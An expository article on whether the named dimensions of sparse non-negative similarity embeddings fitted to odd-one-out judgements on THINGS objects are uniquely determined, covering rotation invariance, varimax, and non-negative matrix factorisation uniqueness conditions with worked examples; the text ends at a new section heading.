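# Identifiability and labelling of dimensions in sparse similarity embeddings

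## Sparse similarity embeddings and the rotation problem

A similarity embedding is a table of numbers chosen to reproduce people's judgements of which objects are alike. Each row stands for an object and each column for a *dimension*, and each entry is the object's *weight* on that dimension. In a *sparse* embedding most weights are zero or close to it, which makes a column easy to inspect. A researcher sorts the objects by their weight, looks at pictures of those with the highest weights and gives the column a name, such as "animal-related" or "metallic".

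The best-known tables of this kind describe the objects in THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with photographs. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) reported 49 dimensions for these objects in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected about three times as many judgements and reported 66 dimensions in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for photographs of materials such as cloth or stone.

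Such a list can be read literally, as an inventory of the properties by which people compare things, only if two conditions hold. The 49 or 66 dimensions must be the only ones that fit the judgements, though a quite different set of columns might fit them just as well. The names must also match what the columns represent. Other research already relies on the tables. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses one as a "ground-truth human semantic space" for judging language models.

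### The odd-one-out task

The judgements come from a task in which Zheng and colleagues showed online workers three photographs, without captions, and asked which object was least like the other two. Picking the odd one out amounts to picking the most similar pair, and the analysis treats each answer as a choice of that pair.

The third object supplies a context. A tomato goes with milk if the third picture is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third picture is wine. Shown with a lipstick and a rock, the tomato might go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Much of the task's appeal is that nobody has to put the reason into words. When researchers ask people to list an object's properties instead, the lists have odd gaps. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) point out in *VICE* that a person may leave out "is an animal"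 but include "is found in Florida".

With 1,854 objects there are about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The 2019 analysis used 1,450,119 of them, a little over one in a thousand, after Zheng and colleagues excluded participants who answered too fast or too mechanically. The 2023 collection has 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people, which is still under half a per cent of the possible number. In the earlier dataset, an average pair of objects appeared together in only two or three trials. That is too few to estimate the similarity of two particular objects directly, so the estimate also has to use all the other judgements involving either object.

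### The SPoSE model

Zheng and colleagues fitted the choices with a model called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), which gives each object $i$ a row of non-negative weights $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ip}$. They wanted to read each weight as the degree to which some aspect of meaning is present, and a negative degree has no obvious reading. They followed Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), who built sparse, non-negative word embeddings from web text in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. That paper argued partly that it would be wasteful for people to store negative facts, such as that dogs do not have wheels.

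The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their rows. Multiply the two weights in each column, then add up the results:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{f=1}^{p} x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

A column contributes to the similarity between two objects only when both have weight on it. If $X$ is the table, with one row per object, then $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between every pair of objects.

People disagree with one another, and with themselves, so the model predicts probabilities. For a triplet $i, j, k$, the probability that a person pairs $i$ with $j$ is

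$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This formula is a softmax over the three pairs. For example, one triplet that Zheng and colleagues mention is an abacus, a beetle and a bison. Suppose there are two columns, "animal" and "metallic", with invented weights of (1.5, 0.2) for the beetle, (1.6, 0) for the bison and (0, 1) for the abacus. The similarity of beetle and bison is 1.5 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. The similarity is 0.2 for beetle and abacus, and 0 for bison and abacus. The exponentials of these similarities are 11.02, 1.22 and 1, which add up to 13.24. The model therefore predicts that 11.02/13.24, or 83%, of people will pair the beetle with the bison and leave out the abacus. The other two pairings get 9% and 8%.

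The predictions depend only on the differences between the three similarities, because adding the same amount to all three multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. A column in which every object had the same weight would therefore not change any prediction.

Fitting means searching for the table that minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{trials}} \log P(\text{chosen pair}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{f} x_{if} \qquad \text{with all } x_{if} \ge 0$$

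The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gave high probability to the pairs people chose. (The 2019 paper prints this term without its minus sign; Muttenthaler and colleagues give it correctly.) The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of all the weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets its strength, and Zheng and colleagues chose 0.008 because that value predicted a held-out tenth of the judgements best. They started with 90 columns and discarded the many that the penalty had shrunk almost to zero, which left 49.

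### Why the judgements leave the axes free

The likelihood depends on $X$ only through $XX^\top$, and many different tables share the same $XX^\top$. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, which is to say a rotation or reflection of the axes, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Replace $X$ by $XQ$:

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

Rotating the table does not change any similarity, so it does not change any choice probability either. More judgements cannot determine the rotation, because they only sharpen the estimate of the similarities, which are the same for all the rotated tables. The ambiguity is large, since a rotation of 49 columns has 1,176 free angles and a rotation of 66 columns has 2,145.

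Three objects and two columns are enough to illustrate the rotation problem. With columns labelled "metal" and "wood", a wrench is at (2, 0), a hammer at (1, 1) and a log at (0, 2). We then rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

| Object | Metal | Wood | Rotated column 1 | Rotated column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrench | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Hammer | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Log | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

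In both versions the wrench and the hammer have similarity 2, the hammer and the log have 2, and the wrench and the log have 0. But an analyst who saw only the rotated columns would not label them "metal" and "wood". Column 1 has the same value for every object, so the analyst might call it "solid object". Column 2 runs from metal to wood, with the hammer in the middle. A constant column doesn't change any prediction, so the analyst could delete column 1 and account for the same choices with a single dimension.

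The difference affects explanations of what people do. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) assigns each human choice to one of the 66 dimensions by deleting the dimensions one at a time and finding the most influential one. For example, the model gives a probability of 0.47 to a person pairing the wrench with the hammer. Deleting "metal" lowers the probability to 0.11 and deleting "wood" raises it to 0.79, so the person apparently chose by metal. In the rotated table, deleting column 1 leaves the probability at 0.47 and deleting column 2 lowers it to 0.33, so the same person apparently chose by position on the scale from metal to wood.

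SPoSE rules out the rotated table in this example because it forbids negative weights, and the wrench has a weight of −1.41. The penalty also favours the original table, whose weights sum to 6, against 7.07 for the rotated one (ignoring signs). The judgements alone would not settle the choice, so SPoSE's answer to the rotation problem depends on two assumptions, the constraint and the penalty. Whether the constraint rules out a rotation also depends on the objects. If all three had been well away from the axes, at positions like (3, 2), a small rotation would have left every weight positive. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which non-negativity does or does not fix the axes.

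Researchers who study how to place points from comparisons such as "i is closer to j than to k" accept this limit. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) aims to recover points only up to an orthogonal transformation, because such a transformation preserves all the distances. In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) proved that for points on a sphere, error-free comparisons alone determine the whole arrangement up to an orthogonal transformation as the number of objects grows. The theorem does not apply directly to SPoSE, because SPoSE's rows do not lie on a sphere and people's choices are far from error-free. Still, it suggests that we can reasonably hope to recover the similarity structure from this kind of data.

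Many studies need only the relative positions of items. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) compares a map of human values from a language model's embeddings with one from people's ratings, after rotating one map to match the other as closely as possible. The rotation is harmless here because the finding is about which values lie near each other, but it would be a problem if the finding were about the axes.

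### How older methods chose their axes

Psychologists encountered this freedom generations before SPoSE and mostly settled it by convention. Principal component analysis, as *Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) defines it, uses the orthogonal directions of greatest variance as its axes. Barring ties, this rule gives one answer, but the resulting axes may not be interpretable. For the wrench, the hammer and the log, the direction of greatest variance is the scale from metal to wood, so principal component analysis would return the rotated table.

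Murphy and colleagues built word embeddings using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. The nearest neighbours of *pear* were *mango*, *plum*, *cranberry*, *blueberry* and *melon*, but the top words on the dimension where *pear* had its largest weight were *action*, *records*, *government*, *record* and *search*. Their non-negative sparse model reached about the same peak performance on tests of human similarity judgement. They also showed people the top five words of a dimension plus one intruder and asked them to spot the intruder. With 300 dimensions in each model, people succeeded for 92% of the sparse model's dimensions and 46% of the other's, where guessing would give 17%. The two models are not exact rotations of each other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of axes, but it does show that a model can capture similarity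 well without having dimensions that are easy to interpret. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, likewise note that the axes from principal component analysis and multidimensional scaling are often hard to interpret beyond the first few.

Factor analysts, who explain scores on many tests by a few underlying factors, instead rotate the factors after fitting them. In the 1930s and 1940s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked for "simple structure", roughly the rotation with the most zeros, and found it by hand from plots. Statisticians objected, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors follow a normal distribution, every rotation fits equally well, which makes it hard to see how anyone could interpret any one of them.

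Henry Kaiser had no patience with the hand-drawn part either. "Scientifically, of course, this was nonsense", he wrote, in a line that a retrospective in *Psychometrika* quotes. His replacement, which Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, set out in detail, was a formula to maximise. Write $a_{if}$ for the weights after rotation and $n$ for the number of rows:

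$$V = \sum_{f} \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_{if}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_{if}^2\right)^2 \right]$$

The varimax criterion is the variance of the squared weights within each column, summed over columns. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many near zero. An earlier criterion, quartimax, did the same for rows, but Kaiser disliked that it tended to produce one general factor on which everything loaded. In the three-object example, the "metal" and "wood" axes score 5.78, the maximum over all rotations, while the axes rotated by 45 degrees score 0.89. Varimax therefore selects the "metal" and "wood" axes and principal components does not, although both sets of axes give the same similarities.

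Kaiser thought a rotation should be judged mainly by whether the factors stay the same when the set of tests changes, and he offered a proof that varimax factors do so in a special case with two factors. The *Psychometrika* retrospective criticises this proof because, in that case, it would also work for *minimising* the varimax criterion.

Rohe and Zeng (2020) gave a better defence much later, in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. They argue that the statisticians' objection depends on the normal distribution, which is the only distribution of independent variables that rotation leaves unchanged. If the true weights are independent from column to column and have heavier tails than a normal distribution, a preferred orientation exists and varimax finds it, up to the order and sign of the columns. Sparsity helps because any variable that is zero more than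 five times in six, but not always, is heavy-tailed in the required sense, so on this view Thurstone's zeros were evidence about the axes.

This means that not every choice of rotation is a mere convention, but it does not settle the matter for SPoSE. The independence assumption looks doubtful, since Mahner and colleagues describe SPoSE's dimensions as correlated. In the 49-column table, the median object had non-zero weight on 14 columns, so about 71% of its entries were zero, which is below the threshold of five in six. That threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so missing it proves little either way.

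### Four claims in one table

A published table of named dimensions makes four claims at once, and they need different evidence.

There is good evidence that the similarities are right. Zheng and colleagues put 1,000 new triplets to 25 people each and kept the 614 with at least 20 usable answers. Their model predicted the choices with 63.7% accuracy. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree, no model could have beaten 67.3%, the noise ceiling. The researchers also collected judgements on every possible triplet of 48 objects. Predicted and observed similarities correlated at 0.90, even though the model had been refitted without any trial that contained two of those objects. But every rotated table would have scored exactly the same on both tests.

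The claim that the *axes* are right therefore needs other evidence. Mahner and colleagues give the example that knowing a dog is more like a cow than like a car does not reveal whether animacy, naturalness, size or shape is responsible. To infer the axes from the similarities, a researcher has to show that non-negativity and sparsity allow only one set of axes, or at least that the same axes keep appearing.

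The *number* of dimensions is a further claim. Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions, while the earlier analysis found 49 with the same objects and model. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* gets 30 from a released SPoSE table by keeping enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance for the paper's 128 concepts. None of these counts need be a mistake, because they follow from different rules for when a dimension is worth keeping. Saying that people use 66 dimensions assumes one of these rules without stating it.

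The last claim is that the *label* is right. SPoSE uses no words, so a label is a researcher's later hypothesis about a column, and it can be wrong even if the column is right. One of the 49 columns closely tracks the property "made of metal", but Zheng and colleagues note that a column like this can also reflect membership of a category whose members tend to share the material. If the highest-scoring pictures were all wrenches and saws, "metallic" and "tool" would both seem like good labels, and choosing between them would not change the model's fit.

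## When non-negativity fixes the axes

In the example of the wrench, the hammer and the log, non-negativity ruled out even a slight turn of the axes, because the wrench lay exactly on the metal axis and the log exactly on the wood axis. Real embeddings have dozens of columns, and their objects may lie well away from every axis. In that case, whether the axes can turn depends on how the objects are spread out.

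### Pure objects

A *pure object* has weight on only one dimension. If every dimension has at least one pure object and $X$ has full column rank (no column is a weighted sum of the others), then only one non-negative table with that many columns fits the similarities, apart from the order of the columns.

To prove this, let $Y$ be any other non-negative table with the same number of columns and the same similarities, so that $YY^\top = XX^\top$. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ span the same space, so $Y = XQ$ for some square matrix $Q$. Substituting gives $X(QQ^\top - I)X^\top = 0$, and because $X$ has full column rank, $QQ^\top = I$. Therefore $Y$ is a rotation or reflection of $X$.

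A pure object for dimension $k$ has weight $\alpha$ on that dimension and zero on all others, so its row in $XQ$ is $\alpha$ times the $k$-th row of $Q$. Since $Y$ has no negative weights, the $k$-th row of $Q$ has no negative entries. Every dimension has a pure object, so $Q$ has no negative entries.

Any two rows of an orthogonal matrix have a dot product of zero. Because the entries of $Q$ are non-negative, every product in that sum must be zero, so no two rows can have positive entries in the same column. $Q$ has as many columns as rows, and no row is all zeros, so each row has exactly one positive entry. That entry must be 1 because each row has length 1. $Q$ therefore only reorders the columns.

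A nearly pure object fixes the axes nearly as well as a pure one. If an object has weights (2, 0.1, 0.1), the part off the main axis has length 0.14, which is 0.07 times the main weight. By the same argument, no entry in the first row of $Q$ can then fall below −0.07.

Mathematicians use the term *separability* for the condition that every dimension has a pure object. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe this condition as "clearly restrictive in practice", and much of the later work tries to avoid assuming it.

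### Room to turn in two dimensions

With only two dimensions, non-negativity fixes the axes only if at least one object lies on each axis. If no object lies within 20 degrees of either axis, for example, the axes can turn by up to 20 degrees in either direction before any weight becomes negative.

Two objects with vectors of length 1, at 20 and 70 degrees from the first axis, have weights (0.94, 0.34) and (0.34, 0.94). Turning the axes 20 degrees one way changes the weights to (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77). Turning them 20 degrees the other way from their original position gives (0.77, 0.64) and (0, 1). The similarity of the two objects is 0.64 in all three cases, but an analyst would call the first object a pure example of dimension 1 after the first turn and a fairly even mixture of both dimensions after the second.

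*On the number of CP factorizations of a completely positive matrix* (2020) states the two-dimensional condition in terms of the similarities. When the objects don't fall into separate groups with no similarity between them, a rank-2 similarity matrix has a single non-negative factorisation if and only if some pair of non-empty objects has a similarity of exactly zero. Two non-negative rows have a dot product of zero only if they share no column, so with two columns, one object is pure on each.

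### When one dimension lies inside another

A dimension's *support* is the set of objects with non-zero weight on it. With more than two dimensions, the axes can rotate if one dimension's support lies inside another's.

Let $a_i$ be the weights on the wider dimension and $b_i$ the weights on the narrower one, so that every object with some $b$ also has some $a$. Turn these two axes by an angle $\theta$ and leave the others alone:

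$$a'_i = a_i\cos\theta - b_i\sin\theta, \qquad b'_i = a_i\sin\theta + b_i\cos\theta$$

For angles from 0 to 90 degrees, $b'_i$ cannot be negative. The other weight, $a'_i$, stays non-negative as long as $\tan\theta \le a_i/b_i$ for every object with $b_i > 0$. Each of these objects also has $a_i > 0$, so the smallest ratio is positive. Any rotation up to the angle whose tangent equals that ratio therefore keeps both weights non-negative for every object.

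For example, every dessert is a food, so the support of "dessert" lies inside the support of "food". In the table below, each dessert has equal weights on the two dimensions, so the smallest ratio is 1 and the axes can turn by up to 45 degrees.

| Object | Food | Dessert | Rotated column 1 | Rotated column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
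| Ice cream | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions are non-negative, and both give bread and apple a similarity of 1, bread and cake 1, cake and ice cream 2, and the hammer zero with every food. But their columns would get different labels. In the rotated table, column 1 contains only bread and apple, so "plain food" would be a reasonable name for it. Column 2 contains all four foods, with the desserts at twice the weight of the others. Every angle between 0 and 45 degrees gives another valid table, so even error-free judgements could not determine which table is right.

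Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, restate a theorem by Huang and colleagues that a unique factorisation cannot contain nested supports. This means that for each pair of dimensions, some object must have weight on the first and none on the second, and another object must have the reverse. *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory* (2019) derives the same requirement for symmetric factorisation from the conditions needed to block every small rotation. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, point out that this requires zeros in every column, which can be restrictive. For instance, the light spectrum of a material is typically positive at every wavelength.

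The condition also seems hard to meet for object concepts. Zheng and colleagues expected some SPoSE dimensions to indicate membership of categories such as tools, vegetables or vehicles, and everyday categories are often nested. An embedding with one column for animals and another for dogs would have this problem unless some non-dog animal had no weight on "dog" and some object had weight on "dog" but none on "animal". The first requirement is easy to meet. The second is harder, though a dog lead might meet it.

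Exceptions like the dog lead can make a table unique in theory through weights that the data barely determine. Suppose we add a scented candle to the table, with no weight on "food" and 0.05 on "dessert". The candle is a pure dessert object and bread is a pure food object, so the axes are now completely fixed. The 45-degree turn would give the candle weights of about (−0.04, 0.04), which non-negativity forbids. If we make the turn anyway and set the negative weight to zero, the candle's similarity to bread rises from 0 to 0.025. In a triplet of candle, bread and hammer, the predicted share of people who pair the candle with the bread then rises from 33.3% to 33.9%, and detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 answers to that one triplet.

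### Sufficiently scattered objects

Avoiding nested supports is necessary but not sufficient for uniqueness. The best-known guarantee that does not require pure objects is the *sufficiently scattered condition*.

Sufficient scattering is easiest to picture with three dimensions. Non-negative weights put every object in the corner of space between three walls. Seen from inside this corner looking towards the origin, as in a diagram by Fu and colleagues, the walls outline a triangle and each object is a dot in it. Pure objects sit at the triangle's corners. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle touches each side at its midpoint. The objects are sufficiently scattered if a rubber band stretched around the dots encloses the whole circle and touches it only at those three midpoints. Separability is much stricter because it requires the band to fill the entire triangle.

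For $r$ dimensions, the circle becomes a round cone around the diagonal direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$:

$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{ v : v_1 + \dots + v_r \ge \sqrt{r-1}\,\lVert v \rVert \right\}$$

The first part of the condition requires every vector in $\mathcal{C}$ to be a non-negative mixture of the objects' rows. The second part excludes the borderline case in which the band touches the circle at an extra point. It requires that if a vector $q$ has a non-negative dot product with every object, and its entries sum to its length, then $q$ lies along one of the axes. With two dimensions, the cone $\mathcal{C}$ fills the whole quadrant, so the condition again requires pure objects.

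Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami gave the first uniqueness theorem based on this condition in 2014. For a rotation $Q$, the proof is short. Suppose $XQ$ has no negative weights, and let $q$ be a column of $Q$. Then $q$ has a non-negative dot product with every object, and therefore with every vector in $\mathcal{C}$. A vector has a non-negative dot product with all of $\mathcal{C}$ exactly when its entries sum to at least its length. Since $q$ has length 1, its entries sum to at least 1, and the same holds for every column of $Q$. But a rotation does not change the length of $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so the squares of the $r$ column sums add up to $r$. Since each sum is at least 1, they must all equal 1. The second part of the condition then puts every column of $Q$ along an axis, so $Q$ only reorders the dimensions.

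The borderline case shows what can go wrong when no supports are nested. The weights below come from an example by Laurberg and colleagues that Pan and Doshi-Velez reproduce. The colour names are added for illustration.

| Colour | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| Orange | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| Yellow | (0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| Green | (0, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
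| Blue | (0, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Purple | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0) |

A half-turn about the diagonal turns the first table into the second, which in this example replaces each weight with 1 minus its old value. In both tables the colours form a wheel. Neighbours have a similarity of 1, colours two steps apart have 0.5, and opposite colours have 0.25. But the first table groups red with orange, yellow with green and blue with purple, while the second groups orange with yellow, green with blue and purple with red. The similarities give no reason to prefer either grouping, because every colour has the same pattern of similarities to the colours around it.

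Whether non-negativity fixes the axes depends on the exact weights, even among tables that have the same pattern of zeros and no pure object. If we replace every 0.5 in the first table with 0.4, red and orange become more similar than orange and yellow. The objects are then sufficiently scattered, and the half-turn would produce weights of −0.07. If we use 0.6 instead, the half-turn leaves every weight above zero, and the axes can be turned a little further in any direction without making a weight negative.

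Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, use the same algebra to ask when the similarities between patterns of brain activity determine what each neuron does, given that firing rates cannot be negative. Their theorem replaces the round cone with a family of ellipses centred on the average response. If the responses surround any one of these ellipses (and touch it only in the permitted directions), the set of neurons is unique. In one illustration, two model neurons meet this condition when they fire at different places. If the places overlap, the condition fails, and a rotation produces two different neurons with identical similarities. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient and conjecture that it is also necessary.

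### Checking the condition

Testing whether a table is sufficiently scattered is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Gillis and Luce (2024) showed in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* that the test is often feasible when there are few dimensions.

The check for sufficient scattering begins with an easy test that every sufficiently scattered table passes. For each dimension, some mixture of the objects must have zero weight on that dimension and equal weight on all the others. Only objects with exactly zero weight on the dimension can contribute to such a mixture, so sufficient scattering requires zeros, and each column must contain at least $r-1$ of them. If the table passes, a commercial optimiser searches for a vector whose entries sum to 1, whose length is more than 1 and whose dot product with every object is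 non-negative. If such a vector exists, the condition fails. If none exists, the program still has to rule out the borderline case.

For random tables with 10 dimensions and 100 objects, the check took at most a few seconds on average. With 20 dimensions and 200 objects, every run hit the five-minute limit when each object had between 6 and 12 non-zero weights. Running out of time is weak evidence that the condition holds, because the program has searched for a counterexample without finding one. Gillis and Luce also factorised five aerial and satellite-type images into three to seven materials, and checked each result within 15 seconds. Three passed and two failed, including one that had passed the easy test.

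A table can fail the check and still be unique, because the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Nested supports are better evidence that a table is not unique, and a computer can search for them quickly.

### Two statements that seem to conflict

Papers on symmetric non-negative factorisation make uniqueness claims that appear to conflict. In *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Ghita, Desai and colleagues (2026) write that non-negativity removes the rotational ambiguity and "leaves only discrete column permutation". In *Orthogonal Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization under the Stochastic Block Model*, Paul and Chen (2016) prove that the factorisation is "unique up to an orthogonal matrix", which seems to allow every rotation.

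Whenever the number of columns equals the rank of the similarity matrix, the lemma implies that any alternative table must be a rotation or reflection of the first, as in the opening step of the proof about pure objects. Not every rotation or reflection gives a valid alternative, since most make some weight negative. The proof in Paul and Chen obscures this by describing the other solutions as $HQ^\top$ "for any orthogonal matrix $Q$". The number of valid alternatives depends on the table, and if every dimension has pure objects, the only alternatives are reorderings of the dimensions.

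The claim by Ghita and colleagues is correct if the factor is "sufficiently scattered", an assumption they state in the next sentence. Without that assumption the claim is false in general, as the food and dessert example shows. A reader who took only the first sentence would wrongly conclude that any non-negative embedding has fixed axes.

Paul and Chen identify the columns up to permutation alone in a more restricted model of network communities, where the columns must be both non-negative and orthogonal to one another. Non-negative columns can only be orthogonal if they have no objects in common, so every object is pure, meaning that it loads on only one dimension. This suits a network whose members each belong to one community, but it would defeat the purpose of an embedding in which a tomato is both red and edible.

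In a symmetric factorisation, fixing the axes also fixes the sizes of the weights. The same table appears twice in $XX^\top$, so rescaling a column changes the similarities, as Ghita and colleagues note. When a data matrix is instead the product of two different tables, a researcher can double a column of one and halve the matching column of the other without changing the product.

### The 49-dimensional table

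Zheng and colleagues report that objects in the 2019 SPoSE solution had between 3 and 29 non-zero weights. None was strictly pure, so the simple theorem does not apply. Some may have been nearly pure, with one large weight and two tiny ones, but we cannot tell from the counts.

SPoSE might still meet the weaker condition, which requires at least 48 zeros in each of the 49 columns. If the average object resembles the median one, which has 14 non-zero weights, a typical column has about 1,300 zeros, far more than the minimum. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), a review, reports that $r-1$ zeros in each column were nearly always enough in experiments on random tables of 500 rows, and calls this "a fairly mild condition".

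But those experiments placed the zeros at random, whereas the zeros in an embedding of objects follow categories. A hammer, a wrench and a saw probably have zero weight on many of the same dimensions. Nested supports are also most likely in tables with structured zeros, so those experiments provide little evidence about object embeddings.

No one appears to have published a check of the sufficiently scattered condition for the 49-dimensional table or its 66-dimensional successor. A full check at this size may be impractical, given how often the program ran out of time at 20 dimensions. For the 49-dimensional table, the easy test would need only 49 systems of linear inequalities, and a search for nested supports would need only 2,352 comparisons between columns. Both require a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero, because the theorems assume exact zeros and an optimiser may stop at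 0.001. The scented candle example is a reason to try several cut-offs.

It is not yet known whether non-negativity alone fixes the axes of the best-known embeddings. The sparsity penalty may single out one of several non-negative tables that fit equally well, but uniqueness obtained that way depends on different assumptions.

### What odd-one-out choices leave out

So far the argument has assumed that we know the whole similarity matrix. Odd-one-out choices do not supply it, even in unlimited numbers.

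The first gap is the additive constant, which cancels in the softmax formula. For example, raising every similarity by 1 does not change the predicted choices. This matters for the axes because changing the constant can remove the pure objects. The two tables below predict exactly the same choices.

| Object | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Wrench | (2, 0) | (2.22, 0.22) |
| Hammer | (1, 1) | (1.22, 1.22) |
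| Log | (0, 2) | (0.22, 2.22) |

Each of the three similarities is 1 higher in the second table (3, 3 and 1) than in the first (2, 2 and 0). The first table has a pure metal object and a pure wood object, which fix its axes. The second has neither, and its axes can turn by almost 6 degrees either way. The choices alone are not enough to tell whether pure objects exist. The test for a similarity of exactly zero in two dimensions cannot be used here, because the choices do not determine where zero lies on the similarity scale.

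Raising all the similarities by the same amount needs no extra column here because the two original weights add up to 2 for every object, so a constant is already a linear combination of the existing columns. When no linear combination of the columns is constant, it takes an extra column with the same weight for every object. A model that limits the number of columns or penalizes their use would tend to leave that column out.

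The second gap is that the likelihood doesn't include the diagonal of $XX^\top$, which holds each object's similarity to itself, because no trial shows the same object twice. The proof for pure objects used the whole matrix, including the diagonal. Without the diagonal, another table can fit the data equally well without being a rotation of the original. For example, if the wrench is (1, 0), the hammer (2, 2) and the log (0, 1), the three similarities between them are still 2, 2 and 0, but the most metallic object is now the hammer instead of the wrench.

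This freedom shrinks as objects are added. Mahner and colleagues prove that in a matrix of rank $r$, a suitable block of entries determines all the rest. Their formula uses part of the diagonal, but a variant avoids it. Choose two separate groups of $r$ objects, $I$ and $J$, such that the block of similarities between them, $S_{IJ}$, is invertible. For any object $p$ outside both groups,

$$S_{pp} = S_{pJ}\,S_{IJ}^{-1}\,S_{Ip}$$

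Every term on the right-hand side is a similarity between two different objects. The formula requires at least $2r + 1$ objects, which is 99 for 49 dimensions, and THINGS has 1,854. If the similarities were error-free and had rank exactly $r$, the missing diagonal would usually not be a problem.

The weights on a dimension that few objects share can still be undetermined. If only two objects have weight on a dimension, the data determine the product of their weights but not the individual weights. If only one object has weight on it, the dimension doesn't affect any choice. Noise makes the weights even harder to recover, because the formula inverts a matrix of estimates.

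SRF, the factorisation method that Mahner and colleagues introduced in 2026, fills both gaps by convention. It starts from a similarity for each pair, calculated from the $m$ trials in which the pair appeared and the $c$ trials in which people kept it together:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{m_{ij} + 2}$$

This puts every similarity between 0 and 1, which fixes the constant. A pair that appeared eight times, about the average in the larger THINGS dataset, and that nobody chose gets 0.1. SRF also treats the diagonal as observed and sets it to 1 on this scale. These choices are reasonable, but they are assumptions about the similarity scale that cannot be checked against the participants' answers. They also mean that SRF and SPoSE factorise different matrices even when they start from the same judgements, so differences between their dimensions do not necessarily mean that either fit has failed.

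### More dimensions than the rank

All the uniqueness results above require the table to have as many columns as the rank of the similarity matrix, which is the smallest number that could reproduce the matrix if negative weights were allowed. A non-negative table sometimes needs more. *Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Trifactorization* (2021) gives the standard definitions, in which a matrix is *completely positive* if some non-negative table reproduces it exactly, and its *cp-rank* is the smallest number of columns such a table can have. Some matrices are not completely positive even though all their entries are non-negative and a table with negative weights would reproduce them.

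Reproducing a set of similarities can take more non-negative columns than the rank suggests. For example, a red ball, a red box, a blue ball and a blue box can each be given weights of 1 or 0 on "red", "blue", "ball" and "box". Red plus blue equals ball plus box for every object, so the four columns have rank 3. But three non-negative columns cannot reproduce the similarities. The red ball and the blue box have a similarity of 0, as do the red box and the blue ball, so no column can give positive weight to both objects in either pair. Each column can therefore include at most two objects, which means it can account for only one of the four pairs with a similarity of 1.

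Neither uniqueness theorem applies in such cases, because a pure object for every dimension would force the columns to be independent, and so would sufficient scattering. The table may still be unique. A short calculation confirms that these four columns are the only four that work when the diagonal is known. Other columns also work when the diagonal is unknown, since the red ball's weight on "red" can double if the red box's weight halves. Dimensions that cross one set of properties with another, such as colour with shape, will often have this kind of dependence.

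If a model has more columns than it needs to reproduce the similarities with non-negative weights, its solution is never unique. An unused column has an empty support, which lies inside the support of every other column, so the warning sign is always present. In the simplest case, a "food" column with weights of 1 can split into two columns with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which give the same similarities because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. An analyst would easily notice that these two columns are proportional, but other rotations into the spare column mix several dimensions and are harder to recognise.

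Mahner and colleagues argue that symmetric factorisation is fairly insensitive to the wrong number of columns. Under assumptions that include weak overlap between dimensions, they derive a minimum for the relative squared error in the recovered table when the right number is $r^*$ and the model uses $r_2$:

$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{r_2}{r^*}\right)^{1/4}\right)^2$$

With twice as many columns as there should be, the lower bound on the error is only 3.6%. The actual error could be many times larger, so the formula does not show that an embedding with too many columns will keep the right axes.

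## How the sparsity penalty shapes and counts dimensions

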